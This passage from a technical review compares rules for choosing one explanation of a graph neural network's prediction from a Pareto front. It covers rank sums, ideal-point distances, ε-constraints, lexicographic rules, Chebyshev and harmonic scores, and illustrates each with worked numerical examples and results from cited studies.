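Qiu and colleagues look for the k subgraphs that together dominate the most candidates, and show those. In the running example, A, B and C each dominate one candidate, and with k = 2 every pair of them ties at 2. If the list also contained ten slightly worse copies of E, C would dominate eleven candidates and the best pair would have to include C, even though C would be no better an explanation than before. The number of candidates a subgraph dominates depends on how many inferior ones happen to exist, so a high count is not evidence that the subgraph will help a reader.

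Qiu and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard with three measures, even if the number of candidates grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. The hard step is choosing the best k subgraphs. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 subgraphs out of 200. Finding the front is easier, because a computer can compare polynomially many candidates in pairs. The proof requires three measures, so it does not apply to ν and |μ| alone.

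### Peeling the neighbourhood from the outside

To avoid listing every subgraph, Qiu and colleagues start from the whole neighbourhood that can affect the target. The GNN gives the same prediction on this neighbourhood as on the full graph, so it already qualifies as an explanation, though usually a large one. The algorithm then removes edges, beginning with those furthest from the target, which they compare to peeling an onion.

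After each removal, it runs the GNN on the remaining subgraph and on the graph without that subgraph to check whether the subgraph is still a valid explanation. Subgraphs close to the original neighbourhood are likely to pass, so the search finds valid explanations early. GNN-MOExp instead starts with the target alone and adds edges.

The algorithm also uses a looser form of dominance. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Subgraph A approximately dominates subgraph B if A scores at least as high as B on at least one measure and B's score is at most 1 + ε times A's on every measure. For example, let ε be 0.1, and suppose A scores 0.80 and 0.50 while B scores 0.85 and 0.45. Neither dominates the other in the strict sense. But A approximately dominates B, because A scores higher on the second measure and B's 0.85 on the first is less than 1.1 × 0.80 = 0.88.

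This saves work and removes near-duplicates, but the front can now leave out options that some users would prefer. A user who cares mainly about the first measure, for example, would have preferred the second subgraph. The loss is small and ε limits it, but choosing ε means deciding which differences are too small to matter. Applying the rule to ν would also require a new scale, because the rule depends on ratios and ν is never positive.

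As the search produces subgraphs, the algorithm keeps a set of at most k subgraphs. Once the set is full, a new subgraph replaces the member with the lowest count only if the swap raises the total count by a factor of at least 1 + 1/k. With k = 10, the total must rise by at least 10 per cent. Qiu and colleagues prove that the resulting set's total is at least a quarter of the highest possible. If the best ten subgraphs dominate 400 candidates between them, the algorithm's ten dominate at least 100.

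The guarantee covers only the candidates the algorithm has examined, so a much better subgraph may exist in a part of the neighbourhood that the search never reached. The algorithm also uses a weighted sum to decide which edge to remove next, averaging the estimated losses on all the measures with equal weights. This average affects only the order of the search, but an incomplete search can miss candidates that come late in that order.

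Even the most diverse set may contain several subgraphs that share most of their nodes. Qiu and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the algorithm, which uses another weighted sum to reward sets that cover more of the neighbourhood and whose members differ from one another. This version guarantees almost half of the highest possible diversity score, again among the candidates examined.

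In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the outside-in search was on average 6.8 times as fast as Liu and colleagues' method. It took around 150 seconds on a network of 22,470 Facebook pages, and a parallel version handled an artificial graph with about a billion nodes. Qiu and colleagues also report that Liu and colleagues' method sometimes failed to produce explanations because it needed too much memory and time. However, the two methods do different tasks, since one lists every small subgraph and the other examines a selection.

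### Ruling out candidates without examining them

Branch and bound can be much faster than checking every candidate and still find the exact front, because it skips whole groups of candidates that it can prove cannot improve the front. It has recently become faster for tabular data. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) searches a grid of possible changes to a person's data, altering one feature at a time and trying small changes first. It compares counterfactuals by the average change, the largest change and the number of changes. None of these can fall when the search adds another change, so if a solution already found is at least as good on all three, the search can skip the current candidate and everything that builds on it.

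It can also skip a branch if no further change could raise the prediction above the threshold. The method estimates the highest prediction a branch can reach using SHAP values, which divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature. Suppose the current prediction is 0.30, and the search can still change two features, which now contribute −0.04 and 0.02. Removing these contributions gives 0.32. If the highest contributions these features make anywhere in the data are 0.05 and 0.08, adding them gives 0.45. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the search skips the branch.

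The table compares the running times with those of MAPOCAM, an earlier branch-and-bound method. The times are averages for 50 people.

| Dataset and model | MAPOCAM, seconds | P²CE, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, decision trees | 2.23 | 0.93 |
| Taiwan, decision trees | 8.0 | 0.48 |
| Adult, decision trees | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| German Credit, neural network | 49.62 | 9.32 |
| Taiwan, neural network | 118.51 | 0.81 |
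| Adult, neural network | 6.24 | 2.34 |

P²CE's largest speedup over MAPOCAM is about 146-fold, on the Taiwanese credit card data. MAPOCAM can estimate the highest reachable prediction only for decision trees and for models whose output only rises or only falls as a given feature increases, so with a neural network it has to search without that estimate. When both methods had the estimate, P²CE ranged from slightly slower than MAPOCAM to 17 times faster.

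P²CE gives up a little accuracy for this speed. The hypervolume of its fronts was slightly lower than MAPOCAM's in five of the six tests and clearly lower in the sixth (0.48 against 0.58, on Adult with decision trees). One reason is that P²CE deliberately rejects counterfactuals that describe improbable people. The other is that the estimate from SHAP values is not a strict upper limit. A feature's contribution can change when other features change, so the estimate can be wrong and the search may skip a branch that contains a good solution.

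One result on the Adult dataset also shows how much a front depends on its objectives. For a person who worked 30 hours a week and whom the model classified as lower income, P²CE offered three options: working 36 hours with a capital gain of 7,520, working 52 hours, or getting a degree. All three also required the person to marry. None of the three cost functions treats marriage as harder than any other change of category, so nothing in the search discouraged it.

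Most of these savings would not carry over to ν and |μ|. P²CE can skip a branch because costs never fall as the search goes deeper, but adding a paper to a subgraph may improve ν or make it worse. A subgraph with a poor match can therefore lead to one with an excellent match, so the search cannot safely stop there. Qiu and colleagues skip branches in a similar way only for measures that change steadily as a subgraph shrinks, such as conciseness. The limit of four nodes keeps an exact search feasible for Liu and colleagues' two objectives.

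## How is one explanation chosen from the front, and does the weight come back?

Even a complete and exact front does not determine which explanation to show, so a person or a rule has to choose. Doyle-Finch and Freitas note that Pareto methods usually return a large set, and that choosing from it may not be easy for users. Some members are also useless. When classifiers are compared by error and size, for example, the smallest possible classifier tends to stay on the front however many errors it makes. Liu and colleagues make the same complaint about explanations that do well on one objective and badly on the other. If a rule makes the choice, it can weight the objectives implicitly.

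### The rank sum

Liu and colleagues choose an explanation by rank sum. They rank all the candidates by ν and, separately, by |μ|, with 1 as the best rank, and select the candidate whose two ranks have the lowest sum.

Their Theorem 6 states that this candidate is always Pareto-optimal. If the winner, W, were not, some candidate X would be at least as good as W on both objectives and strictly better on one. X would then rank no lower than W on either objective and strictly higher on that one. This would give X a lower rank sum than W, which contradicts the choice of W.

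The proof requires tied candidates to share a rank, a condition that Liu and colleagues use but do not state. Ties on ν are common because pairs with the same explanation subgraph always have the same ν. Suppose two such pairs have |μ| values of 0.35 and 0.30, so the first dominates the second. If a sorting program breaks the tie on ν arbitrarily and puts the second pair ahead, the first pair ranks 2 on ν and 1 on |μ|, while the second ranks 1 on ν and 2 on |μ|. Both rank sums are 3, so the dominated pair has the same rank sum as the pair that dominates it.

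The dominated pair can even win if there is a third tied pair with ν = 0.20. If the program happens to list the tied pairs in the order ν = 0.30, 0.20, 0.35, the dominated pair (0.30) has a rank sum of 1 + 2 = 3, and the pair that dominates it (0.35) has 3 + 1 = 4. Giving tied candidates the same rank prevents this.

Theorem 6 also means the method does not need to compute the front, but skipping this step saves little time with two objectives. Ranking the candidates takes two sorts, while finding the front takes one sort and a single pass through the list.

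### What ranks gain and lose

Liu and colleagues prefer ranks to the preference vector, which was sensitive to differences in range, because ranks solve the problem of scale. Multiplying every ν by 22 or replacing |μ| with its logarithm would not change the order of the candidates or the winner.

Rescaling the objectives to a common range is a weaker remedy. In *An Approach to Ordering Objectives and Pareto Efficient Solutions*, Hönel and Löwe (2022) call the idea that scaled objectives can be compared a fallacy, because the possible solutions are unevenly distributed. They instead replace each value with a score based on its place in the distribution of values. For a finite list of candidates, this score is essentially the value's rank divided by the length of the list.

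However, ranks discard the size of differences. Among A, B and C, moving from A to B worsens ν by 0.08 and moving from B to C worsens it by 0.20, but each move is a drop of one place. The rank sum is a weighted sum of ranks with equal weights, so one place in simulatability counts as much as one place in counterfactual relevance. How much ν or |μ| a place represents depends on how many candidates lie nearby.

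### Dominated candidates decide the winner

Liu and colleagues do not examine the consequences of this, but they are easy to test with the running example. With A, B and C alone, every rank sum is 4. The table shows the effect of adding one dominated candidate from the previous example: D at (−0.05, 0.10), E at (−0.40, 0.60) or F at (−0.15, 0.30).

| Candidates | A | B | C | Added candidate | Winner |
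|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 4 | | three-way tie |
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | A |
| A, B, C, F | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | B |
| A, B, C, E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | C |

Nobody would choose D, E or F, but adding any one of them alone determines whether A, B or C wins. With all six candidates present, A, B and C tie again at 6.

The initial tie always occurs on a front with two objectives, because the order by ν is the exact reverse of the order by |μ|, so m different points all have a rank sum of m + 1. Only dominated candidates can break the tie. If a candidate's rank on each objective is 1 plus the number of candidates that are strictly better on it, its rank sum is 2 plus the number of times another candidate beats it on an objective. The candidates that a Pareto-optimal candidate dominates never beat it, and every other candidate with different values beats it on exactly one objective.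 If no two candidates have identical values, the rank sum therefore selects whichever candidate dominates the most others.

The rank sum violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the requirement that the choice between two options not depend on a third. A weighted sum with a fixed λ satisfies it, because each candidate's score depends only on its own ν and |μ|. Choosing by rank sum is a Borda count with two voters, simulatability and counterfactual relevance. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate receives one point for every candidate ranked below it. A party can therefore help its favourite by also nominating weaker versions of that candidate.

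No other way of using ranks would fully fix this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, any method that combines rankings into one overall ranking, respects dominance and satisfies independence must always follow the same voter. Here the voters are the two objectives, so such a method would rank explanations by one objective and ignore the other. The theorem doesn't apply to the weighted sum because the sum uses the sizes of ν and |μ| as well as their order, which is also why it needs a λ.

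*Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) reports the same effect for a different rule, which combines rankings under many weights. In its example, three Pareto-optimal points tie, but the middle one wins once three dominated points are added. Placing the dominated points near either end would make that end win instead. An advantage of the rule is that it can choose a point in a dent, as it does here. The rank sum can likewise return B, which no λ can.

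### The weight inside the rank sum

The number of subgraphs of each size influences the choice, even though nobody nominates subgraphs strategically and the search lists every valid one. In the toy model with nine identical neighbours, a limit of four nodes allows 9 explanations with one neighbour, 36 with two and 84 with three. Each explanation has one, three or seven possible counterfactual subgraphs, respectively, which makes 705 pairs in total. The table gives the positions of the best pair of each size.

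| Neighbours in G | Number of pairs | Position by ν | Position by absolute μ | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 697 | 1 | 698 |
| 2 | 108 | 589 | 10 | 599 |
| 3 | 588 | 1 | 46 | 47 |

The explanation with three neighbours wins by a wide margin because most pairs have three neighbours, and all of those rank above the smaller explanations on ν. A weighted sum would choose it only if λ were below 0.17. In this model, the rank sum therefore acts like a weighted sum that strongly favours simulatability, even though nobody chose that weighting.

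The rank sums also depend on how ties are handled. The table skips ranks after a tie, so if 588 pairs share first place, the next pair is ranked 589th. If that pair were ranked second instead, all three sizes would have a rank sum of 4. Both conventions satisfy Theorem 6, and Liu and colleagues do not specify which they use.

This may explain the pattern on Citeseer, where simulatability rose and counterfactual relevance fell as the limit on explanation size rose. In the toy model, as the limit rises from two nodes to five, the rank sum chooses one, two, three and then four neighbours. Simulatability improves from −0.125 to −0.006, while counterfactual relevance falls from 0.75 to 0.22. The explanation with one neighbour remains available throughout, and a weighted sum with λ = 0.5 would choose it every time. The rank sum stops choosing it because the larger explanations push it down the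 ranking by ν.

The results on the nine datasets are also consistent with a hidden preference for simulatability. The rank-sum method has the best average ν on all nine and the best average |μ| on none. But real neighbours are not identical, and the other methods differ in more than their selection rule, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### The most balanced ranks

The balanced variant of Liu and colleagues' method also uses ranks, but it chooses the candidate whose two ranks are closest. Among all six candidates, B is third in both rankings and F is fourth in both, so they are equally balanced, although B dominates F. Balance alone does not distinguish a candidate that is good on both objectives from one that is bad on both, so the rule should consider only candidates on the front.

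On the three citation networks, the rank sum had better average simulatability and counterfactual relevance than the balanced variant. On Cora, for instance, it averaged −0.049 for simulatability and 0.467 for counterfactual relevance, compared with −0.108 and 0.455. On the other six datasets, the balanced variant had higher counterfactual relevance but much worse simulatability. On Musae-Facebook, it averaged −1.313 for simulatability and 1.260 for counterfactual relevance, compared with −0.199 and 0.806 for the rank sum. Balanced ranks evidently do not guarantee that an explanation is acceptable on both measures.

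### The candidate nearest to the ideal point

*A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) proposes choosing the candidate nearest to the ideal point, an imaginary candidate with the best value found on every objective. For A, B and C, the ideal point is (−0.02, 0.90), which combines the ν of A with the |μ| of C.

Distances only make sense on a common scale, so the method first rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1. If the ranges come from the front, A's shortfall from the ideal is 0 on ν and 1 on |μ|, C's is 1 and 0, and B's is 0.29 and 0.79. Stępka and colleagues consider three ways to combine the shortfalls:

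| Distance | How it combines the shortfalls | A | B | C | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | adds them | 1 | 1.07 | 1 | A and C |
| Euclidean | takes the straight-line distance | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | B |
| Chebyshev | takes the larger one | 1 | 0.79 | 1 | B |

The Manhattan version is a weighted sum. Dividing ν by its range of 0.28 and |μ| by its range of 0.70 has the same effect as setting λ to 0.28/0.70 = 0.4, the value at which A and C tie. Stępka and colleagues note that this version is equivalent to an unweighted sum of their rescaled criteria. The Euclidean and Chebyshev versions can find B, but they also treat the full range of one objective as equal to the full range of the other.

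Someone therefore has to decide which candidates define the ranges. Suppose the front also includes the earlier candidate that points to the wrong field, with a ν of −3.52 and a |μ| of 4.67. No reader would accept this candidate, but it stretches both ranges and moves the ideal point, so the Euclidean version selects C instead of B.

### How well does the ideal point work in practice?

Stępka and colleagues collected counterfactual explanations from nine methods and chose among them by three criteria: closeness to the person's data, closeness to real examples, and the share of nearby examples that the model assigns to the desired class. For a 24-year-old man in the Adult census data, the methods produced 82 explanations. Five did not change the prediction, and 18 changed his race, sex or native country. Of the remaining 59, 13 were on the front. The ideal-point rule chose one that changed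 only his capital gain, from 0 to 17,327.

They did not let him choose because people choose worse from many options than from a few, and because non-experts find quality measures like these hard to interpret and compare. The second reason applies equally to ν and |μ|.

To test whether one automatic choice could suit different people, they simulated users with every combination of weights on a grid. On the Adult dataset, their method beat each of the nine individual methods for about 85 per cent of the combinations, and lost only when a user cared almost exclusively about one criterion. The results were similar on two other datasets. On the fourth, a competing method was better for many combinations, but 97 per cent of its suggestions changed features that a person cannot change.

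This is good evidence that a compromise can serve many users whose weights are unknown, but weaker evidence against weighted sums. Stępka and colleagues chose the Manhattan version to represent their method, so the successful compromise was apparently itself a sum with equal weights. The simulated users also all traded one criterion for another at a fixed rate, and Stępka and colleagues leave the question of whether real people do so to future research.

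### Bends, corners and representative sets

If a front has a sharp bend, the weight hardly matters. Suppose a candidate K lay at (−0.04, 0.80). Moving from A to K would give up only 0.03 in ν per unit of |μ| gained, while moving from K to C would give up 2.6 per unit. K would have the best weighted sum at every λ between 0.03 and 2.6, so users with very different priorities could agree on it. Such a point is called a knee. *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023), which covers choosing a solution when nobody has stated any preferences, identifies the knee as the solution that is best under the most weights.

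The actual front has no knee, because the amount of one score given up per unit gained in the other falls at B instead of rising. In the toy model, this rate rises only from 0.17 to 0.27. A knee is a good reason to choose a candidate, but a method that has to explain every prediction needs another rule for fronts without one.

The same paper describes choosing the solution with the largest hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of the rectangle between the solution and a reference corner. The position of the corner affects which solution is chosen, as a weight would. With the corner at |μ| = 0 and ν = −1, the areas are 0.196 for A, 0.315 for B and 0.630 for C, so C is chosen. Moving the corner to ν = −0.31 selects B, and moving it to ν = −0.11 selects A.

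A method can return a few explanations instead of one. Finding a small, user-defined set of acceptable solutions is an old aim, which Bentley and Wakefield pursued with genetic algorithms in *Finding Acceptable Solutions in the Pareto-Optimal Range using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithms*. But someone must define what makes a set good. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed many quality measures, each leading to a different way of selecting the set. For example, if the measure rewards distance between members, the best pair from A, B and C is A and C, so the reader never sees B, the compromise.

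### Letting the user choose

All of these rules select an explanation for the user. Doyle-Finch and Freitas warn that automatic selection from a front cannot guarantee the solution that best fits a particular user's preferences. The alternative is to show users the options and ask which they prefer.

The question is easier to answer afterwards, because the user judges particular trade-offs instead of setting one rate for all predictions in advance. The user can also choose B, which no fixed rate would select, and can apply criteria that the objectives leave out, such as whether the cited papers are familiar.

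Asking users to choose takes their time and attention. Choosing among three explanations may be quick, but doing so for each of the about 810 test papers in Cora would take almost seven hours at half a minute per paper. Users also need to understand what they are comparing. A developer debugging a GNN can reasonably study the values of ν and |μ|, but someone who only wants to know why a website classified their paper as databases probably cannot.

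### Choosing by conversation

ParetoChat is meant to make the choice easier by letting users say what they want in ordinary language. Ceyhan developed it at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway and described it in October 2026. A language model translates each request into settings for an optimization program, which returns one solution. The system explains the solution and how it interpreted the request, and the user can save the solution, reject it or ask for something different.

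In one example, a user wanted to balance the cost and duration of deliveries. ParetoChat translated this into weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and found a solution that cost €9,000 and took 36 minutes. The user then asked for a time of around 30 minutes and received an option at €25,000 and 34 minutes. The user found this too expensive and asked for something in between. ParetoChat then offered a solution at €14,000 and 35 minutes, which the user wanted to keep.

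The user never gave numerical weights, but the first answer was sensitive to them. The program rescales both objectives by their ranges among the 14 available options. With a weight of 0.52 on time instead of 0.50, it would have returned the €14,000 solution as its first answer. Removing one dominated option (€5,000 and 50 minutes, when €5,000 and 49 minutes was also available) would have had the same effect, because it shortens the range of times from 20 minutes to 19. The user corrected for this sensitivity by reacting to actual solutions during the conversation.

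Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with a second language model in the role of the user. A hidden formula scored each solution this simulated user saw. The simulated user reviewed an average of 5 to 7 solutions per session with ParetoChat, compared with 9 to 25 with two established interactive methods. When the formula was a weighted sum, ParetoChat's final choice came closest to the best score on only one of the four problem types, knapsack problems with two objectives. When the formula was nonlinear, its final choice ranked last of the three methods on every problem type.

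ParetoChat found the best solution more often when conversations were longer. On problems with three objectives, where the front averaged almost 5,000 solutions, it succeeded in only 1 of 30 sessions. After Ceyhan instructed the simulated user to continue for at least 15 rounds, it succeeded in 9 of 30, but the user had to review about 11 solutions instead of 6. The tests involved no human users, so they do not show whether people would find the process less tiring or be happier with their choices.

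A trial on real courier data also showed how the translation can fail. A user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay, and ParetoChat put a weight of 0.8 on delay and returned a total of 288 minutes. When the user asked for the minimum again, it returned the same solution. After a third request, it raised the weight to 0.9, which cut the delay to 285 minutes. It gave delay absolute priority only when the user named the technical method, and the resulting solution did not reduce the delay further and was worse on another objective. Because ParetoChat displays its settings, a user can notice the mistake, but recognizing that a weight of 0.8 does not mean "as low as possible" takes some of the expertise the system is supposed to replace.

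Ceyhan plans to learn users' preferences from records of these conversations so that the company's software can make later decisions without asking. For GNN explanations, if a user trades one criterion for the other at a fixed rate, choosing A over C shows that their λ is below 0.4, and further choices on other papers would narrow the range. A weight estimated this way would be based on choices between real explanations, but it would not represent any user who chose B.

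## Can a different single score or a minimum requirement do the job?

No value of λ suits a user who prefers B, but several other simple rules select B without a Pareto search. Each requires the user to specify something else in place of λ.

### A minimum for simulatability

One option is to set a minimum for ν and choose the candidate with the highest |μ| among those that meet it:

maximize |μ| subject to ν ≥ −ε.

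Setting a minimum requirement is called the ε-constraint method, which Emmerich and Deutz describe as optimizing one objective and turning the others into constraints. The user sets ε, the largest mismatch they will accept. The method suits readers who dismiss any explanation that fails to reproduce the prediction, as the 2021 user study suggests many do.

| Minimum for ν | Candidates that pass | Winner |
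|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | none | none |
| −0.05 | A | A |
| −0.12 | A and B | B |
| −0.30 | A, B and C | C |

A suitable minimum can select any Pareto-optimal candidate, even one in a dent. To select B, the user can set the minimum to B's ν. No other candidate that passes can have a higher |μ|, because it would then dominate B, which is Pareto-optimal. If two passing candidates share the highest |μ|, the tie should go to the one with the better ν, because it dominates the other.

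A minimum can be easier to judge than a weight. With two fields and a full-graph probability of 0.90, a minimum of −0.12 means that the explanation alone must give a probability of at least about 0.78. But the same minimum is much looser when the GNN is less confident. If the full-graph probability is 0.60, an explanation that gives 0.43 still passes, although it points to the wrong field. Requiring the same predicted class as well would be safer.

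A minimum of −0.12 also rejects a candidate with a ν of −0.13, however high its |μ| is. Simulatability doesn't affect the ranking of the candidates that pass, so B would beat A even if B's |μ| were only 0.21.

Goal programming softens this cutoff by setting a target for each objective and penalizing only the shortfalls. With targets of −0.12 for ν and 0.30 for |μ|, B meets both. A misses the target for |μ| by 0.10, and C misses the target for ν by 0.18, so B ranks first whatever weights the user gives the shortfalls.

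The weights matter again when no candidate meets both targets. With targets of −0.05 for ν and 0.50 for |μ|, the shortfalls add up to 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.25 for C, so B wins. Emmerich and Deutz divide each shortfall by its target so that users can read it as a percentage. The totals become 60 per cent for A, 130 per cent for B and 500 per cent for C, so A wins. Dividing by the targets makes a shortfall in ν count ten times as much as an equal shortfall in |μ|.

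### Simulatability first, counterfactual relevance second

A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives by priority, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second letter only to break ties. Exact ties can be rare, so the rule usually includes a tolerance, t, and treats smaller differences as ties. With simulatability first, the rule is

maximize |μ| subject to ν ≥ (best available ν) − t.

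The best ν is A's −0.02. The rule selects A if t is below 0.08, B if t is at least 0.08 but below 0.28, and C if t is 0.28 or more. It therefore works like a minimum requirement set relative to the best candidate, so at least one candidate always passes. But if even the best candidate reproduces the prediction badly, the rule still returns a bad explanation.

Doyle-Finch and Freitas argue that users find it easier to rank objectives than to give them numerical weights. They describe tolerances of 0.01 to 0.05 as typical when each objective runs from 0 to 1. If ν is rescaled so that C scores 0 and A scores 1, B scores 0.71, so a typical tolerance would select A. Selecting B would take a tolerance of 0.29. Choosing a tolerance that large means deciding how much simulatability to give up, rather than ignoring negligible differences, so the user would have to justify it just as they would have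 to justify λ.

A large tolerance can also produce circular preferences. If t is 0.25 and the rule compares two candidates at a time, B beats A because their ν values are close enough to count as tied and B has the higher |μ|. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their ν values differ by 0.28, which exceeds the tolerance. Comparing each candidate with the one that has the best ν avoids the circle and selects B, but C would win if A were not available.

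### A lexicographic search against a Pareto search

Doyle-Finch and Freitas tested a lexicographic search for counterfactual explanations of tabular data. They modified MOC, the Pareto search by Dandl and colleagues, by replacing the step that selects parents for new candidates and returning one counterfactual instead of a whole front. Their version prioritizes validity first, meaning that the suggested change leads to the desired prediction. The size of the change and the number of changed features come next, in either order, and similarity to real data comes last. The tolerance was 0.01.

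The experiments covered five datasets and three types of model, with about 50 people in most of the 15 combinations. About 94 per cent of the counterfactuals from the lexicographic search were valid, compared with 45 per cent of those from the Pareto search.

This comparison favours the lexicographic search because the Pareto figure counts every member of every front. The Pareto search returned about 69 times as many counterfactuals, so a user could discard the invalid ones and often still have many to choose from. The result does not show that a Pareto search fails to find valid counterfactuals.

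The researchers also compared individual counterfactuals from the two searches. In about 90 per cent of pairs, neither dominated the other. The one from the Pareto search dominated in 8 to 9 per cent of pairs, and the one from the lexicographic search in 0.5 per cent. Under the lexicographic rule, the counterfactual from the lexicographic search was better in 82 to 88 per cent of the same pairs. Each search did better by its own standard, and the researchers did not test which counterfactuals users preferred.

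In half of the runs, the researchers extended the validity measure to reward counterfactuals that still work when someone overshoots the advice, for example by earning £55,000 instead of the suggested £50,000. About 98 per cent of the lexicographic counterfactuals were valid with this extension, compared with 89 per cent without it.

The tolerance probably explains part of this difference. Without the extension, a change that raises the probability of approval to 0.495 is only 0.005 short of the required 0.5, so it counts as tied with a valid change. It can then be chosen because it requires less of the applicant, even though the bank would still refuse them. For one type of model on the FICO credit data, about three-quarters of the lexicographic counterfactuals were valid, but the average shortfall was 0.001. With the extension, valid counterfactuals could score up to a full point better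 than invalid ones. This broke the ties, and all the lexicographic counterfactuals were valid. A strict minimum of 0.5 would also have excluded the near misses.

### Judging an explanation by its weaker side

A score can also limit compensation by giving more influence to whichever objective has the lower value. This requires both objectives to be on a common scale. In the table, 0 is the worst value for each objective among A, B and C, and 1 is the best.

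| Candidate | ν, rescaled | Absolute μ, rescaled | Average | Lower value | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Equal weights again favour A and C. Choosing the candidate whose lower value is highest selects B. This is the Chebyshev rule from the discussion of the ideal point, expressed as a score instead of a distance. The harmonic mean of two values a and b, 2ab/(a + b), also selects B. It lets a high value partly make up for a low one but stays close to the lower value. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.18, while their average is 0.50.

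Emmerich and Deutz describe a compromise that adds a multiple of the lowest value to the average. Here, B scores highest if the multiplier is more than one-sixth. B's average is only slightly below that of A and C, so a mild penalty for imbalance is enough to put B first.

B's win is less impressive than it looks. On any front of three points, each end is the worst candidate on one objective and gets a zero there after rescaling, so the middle candidate always wins under both the lower value and the harmonic mean. B would still win at (−0.29, 0.21), with rescaled values of 0.04 and 0.01, even though it would be almost as bad as C on simulatability and almost as bad as A on counterfactual relevance.

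The result also depends on which other candidates are present. Adding the earlier candidate E, at (−0.40, 0.60), extends the range of ν and raises C's rescaled ν from 0 to 0.26. C's lower value is then 0.26 and B's is still 0.21, so C wins. The harmonic mean also switches to C. Adding E changes both results even though C dominates E and nobody would choose it.

Fixed scales prevent this, but someone has to choose their endpoints, and that choice can change the winner just as a choice of weights can. If |μ| runs from 0 to 1 and ν from −0.40 to 0, the lower of the two rescaled scores is 0.20 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C, so B wins. If the scale for ν starts at −0.50 instead, C's lower score rises to 0.40 and C wins.

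The Chebyshev rule can also use explicit weights, with w on a candidate's shortfall from the best ν and 1 − w on its shortfall from the best |μ|. The rule then selects the candidate whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. With the ranges from the table, it selects C if w is below 0.44, B if w is between 0.44 and 0.78, and A if w is above 0.78. Varying w therefore finds all three candidates, including B, which varying λ never finds. Emmerich and Deutz state more generally that every point on a Pareto front is a best solution for some choice of Chebyshev weights.

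They also warn that the rule can return dominated candidates. If the weights are equal, a candidate with rescaled values of 0.50 and 0.21 would tie with B, although B dominates it. The usual fix, the augmented Chebyshev score, adds a very small multiple of the weighted sum to break such ties.

### How four scores behave on curved fronts

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, examined how the choice of score affects which solution wins. The study used two artificial fronts, one convex and one concave, each with two costs that run from 0 to 1. Because of their shapes, a weighted sum can reach the interior of the convex front but only the ends of the concave one. Frommann represented each front by 10,001 points and recorded each score's winner at 99 settings of that score's main parameter.

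The four scores were:

- **The weighted sum.** Its parameter is the weight on one cost.
- **The augmented Chebyshev score.** It uses the same kind of weight but penalizes the larger weighted cost.
- **A desirability score.** It converts each cost c into a desirability of 1 − c² and multiplies the two desirabilities together, using exponents as weights.
- **A fuzzy-logic score.** It rates each cost by degree as desirable, tolerable or undesirable and combines the ratings with if-then rules. Its parameter is a reference point on the front, and "tolerable" means close to that point.

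On the concave front, the weighted sum selected only the two ends, as expected. The Chebyshev score selected solutions along almost the whole front. The desirability score avoided the ends and favoured solutions near the balanced one, where both costs are about 0.56.

Frommann points out that the desirability score avoids the ends of the front partly because of how it converts costs. Each end has a cost of 1 on one objective, which gives a desirability of 0 and makes the whole product 0. A and C also get a product of 0 when rescaling gives them a zero.

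The fuzzy-logic score depended heavily on its rules. With a rule that the result is tolerable if both costs are tolerable, the score selected the same end of the concave front at every setting. Changing the rule's conclusion from "tolerable" to "desirable" spread the selected solutions almost evenly along the front. Adding a second rule, that the result is undesirable if either cost is undesirable, concentrated them near the balanced solution. Users of this score don't set numerical weights, but the wording of the rules influences the result just as much.

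On the convex front, every score can reach interior solutions, but the weighted sum selected solutions near the ends more often, while the desirability and fuzzy-logic scores mostly selected solutions near the middle. A score therefore makes some compromises more likely to be selected than others, even when it can reach all of them.

Frommann concludes that no score is best in general and that users should choose one that matches how they want to make the decision. The study clearly demonstrates what the formulas do, but it did not involve explanations or users. It also did not vary secondary settings such as the shape of the desirability curve. Frommann wrote the fuzzy-logic software used in the study but does not claim in the paper that the fuzzy-logic score is superior.

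### CF²'s harmonic mean

Tan and colleagues avoid rescaling by measuring what percentage of a method's explanations are sufficient and what percentage are necessary. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages.

On Mutag₀, CF-GNNExplainer, which searches only for necessary explanations, achieved 96.3 per cent necessity but only 7.5 per cent sufficiency. The average of these figures is 51.9, which looks moderate, but their harmonic mean is 13.9, compared with 98.7 for CF².

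To check the score, Tan and colleagues ranked four methods by the harmonic mean and by F₁ score on three datasets where the correct explanations are known. F₁ combines the share of selected edges that are correct with the share of correct edges that are selected. The two rankings agreed on all three datasets, although a ranking by plain accuracy matched the harmonic mean on only one. Ranking by the average of sufficiency and necessity would have agreed with the F₁ ranking on only two. On BA-Shapes, the Gem method ranks last by this average, although it had the second-highest F₁ score. This is some evidence for penalizing imbalance, but the averages of the three lower-ranked methods on BA-Shapes are within about two points of each other.

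The harmonic mean works for comparing CF² with other methods but not for choosing among A, B and C, because a single explanation is either sufficient or not and either necessary or not. CF² also doesn't use the harmonic mean in its search, which relies on the weighted loss with α and λ.

Even for comparing methods, the harmonic mean doesn't show how many explanations are both sufficient and necessary. If 50 of a method's 100 explanations are sufficient and 50 are necessary, the harmonic mean is 50 per cent whether the same 50 have both qualities or no explanation has both.

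### NSEG's joint probability

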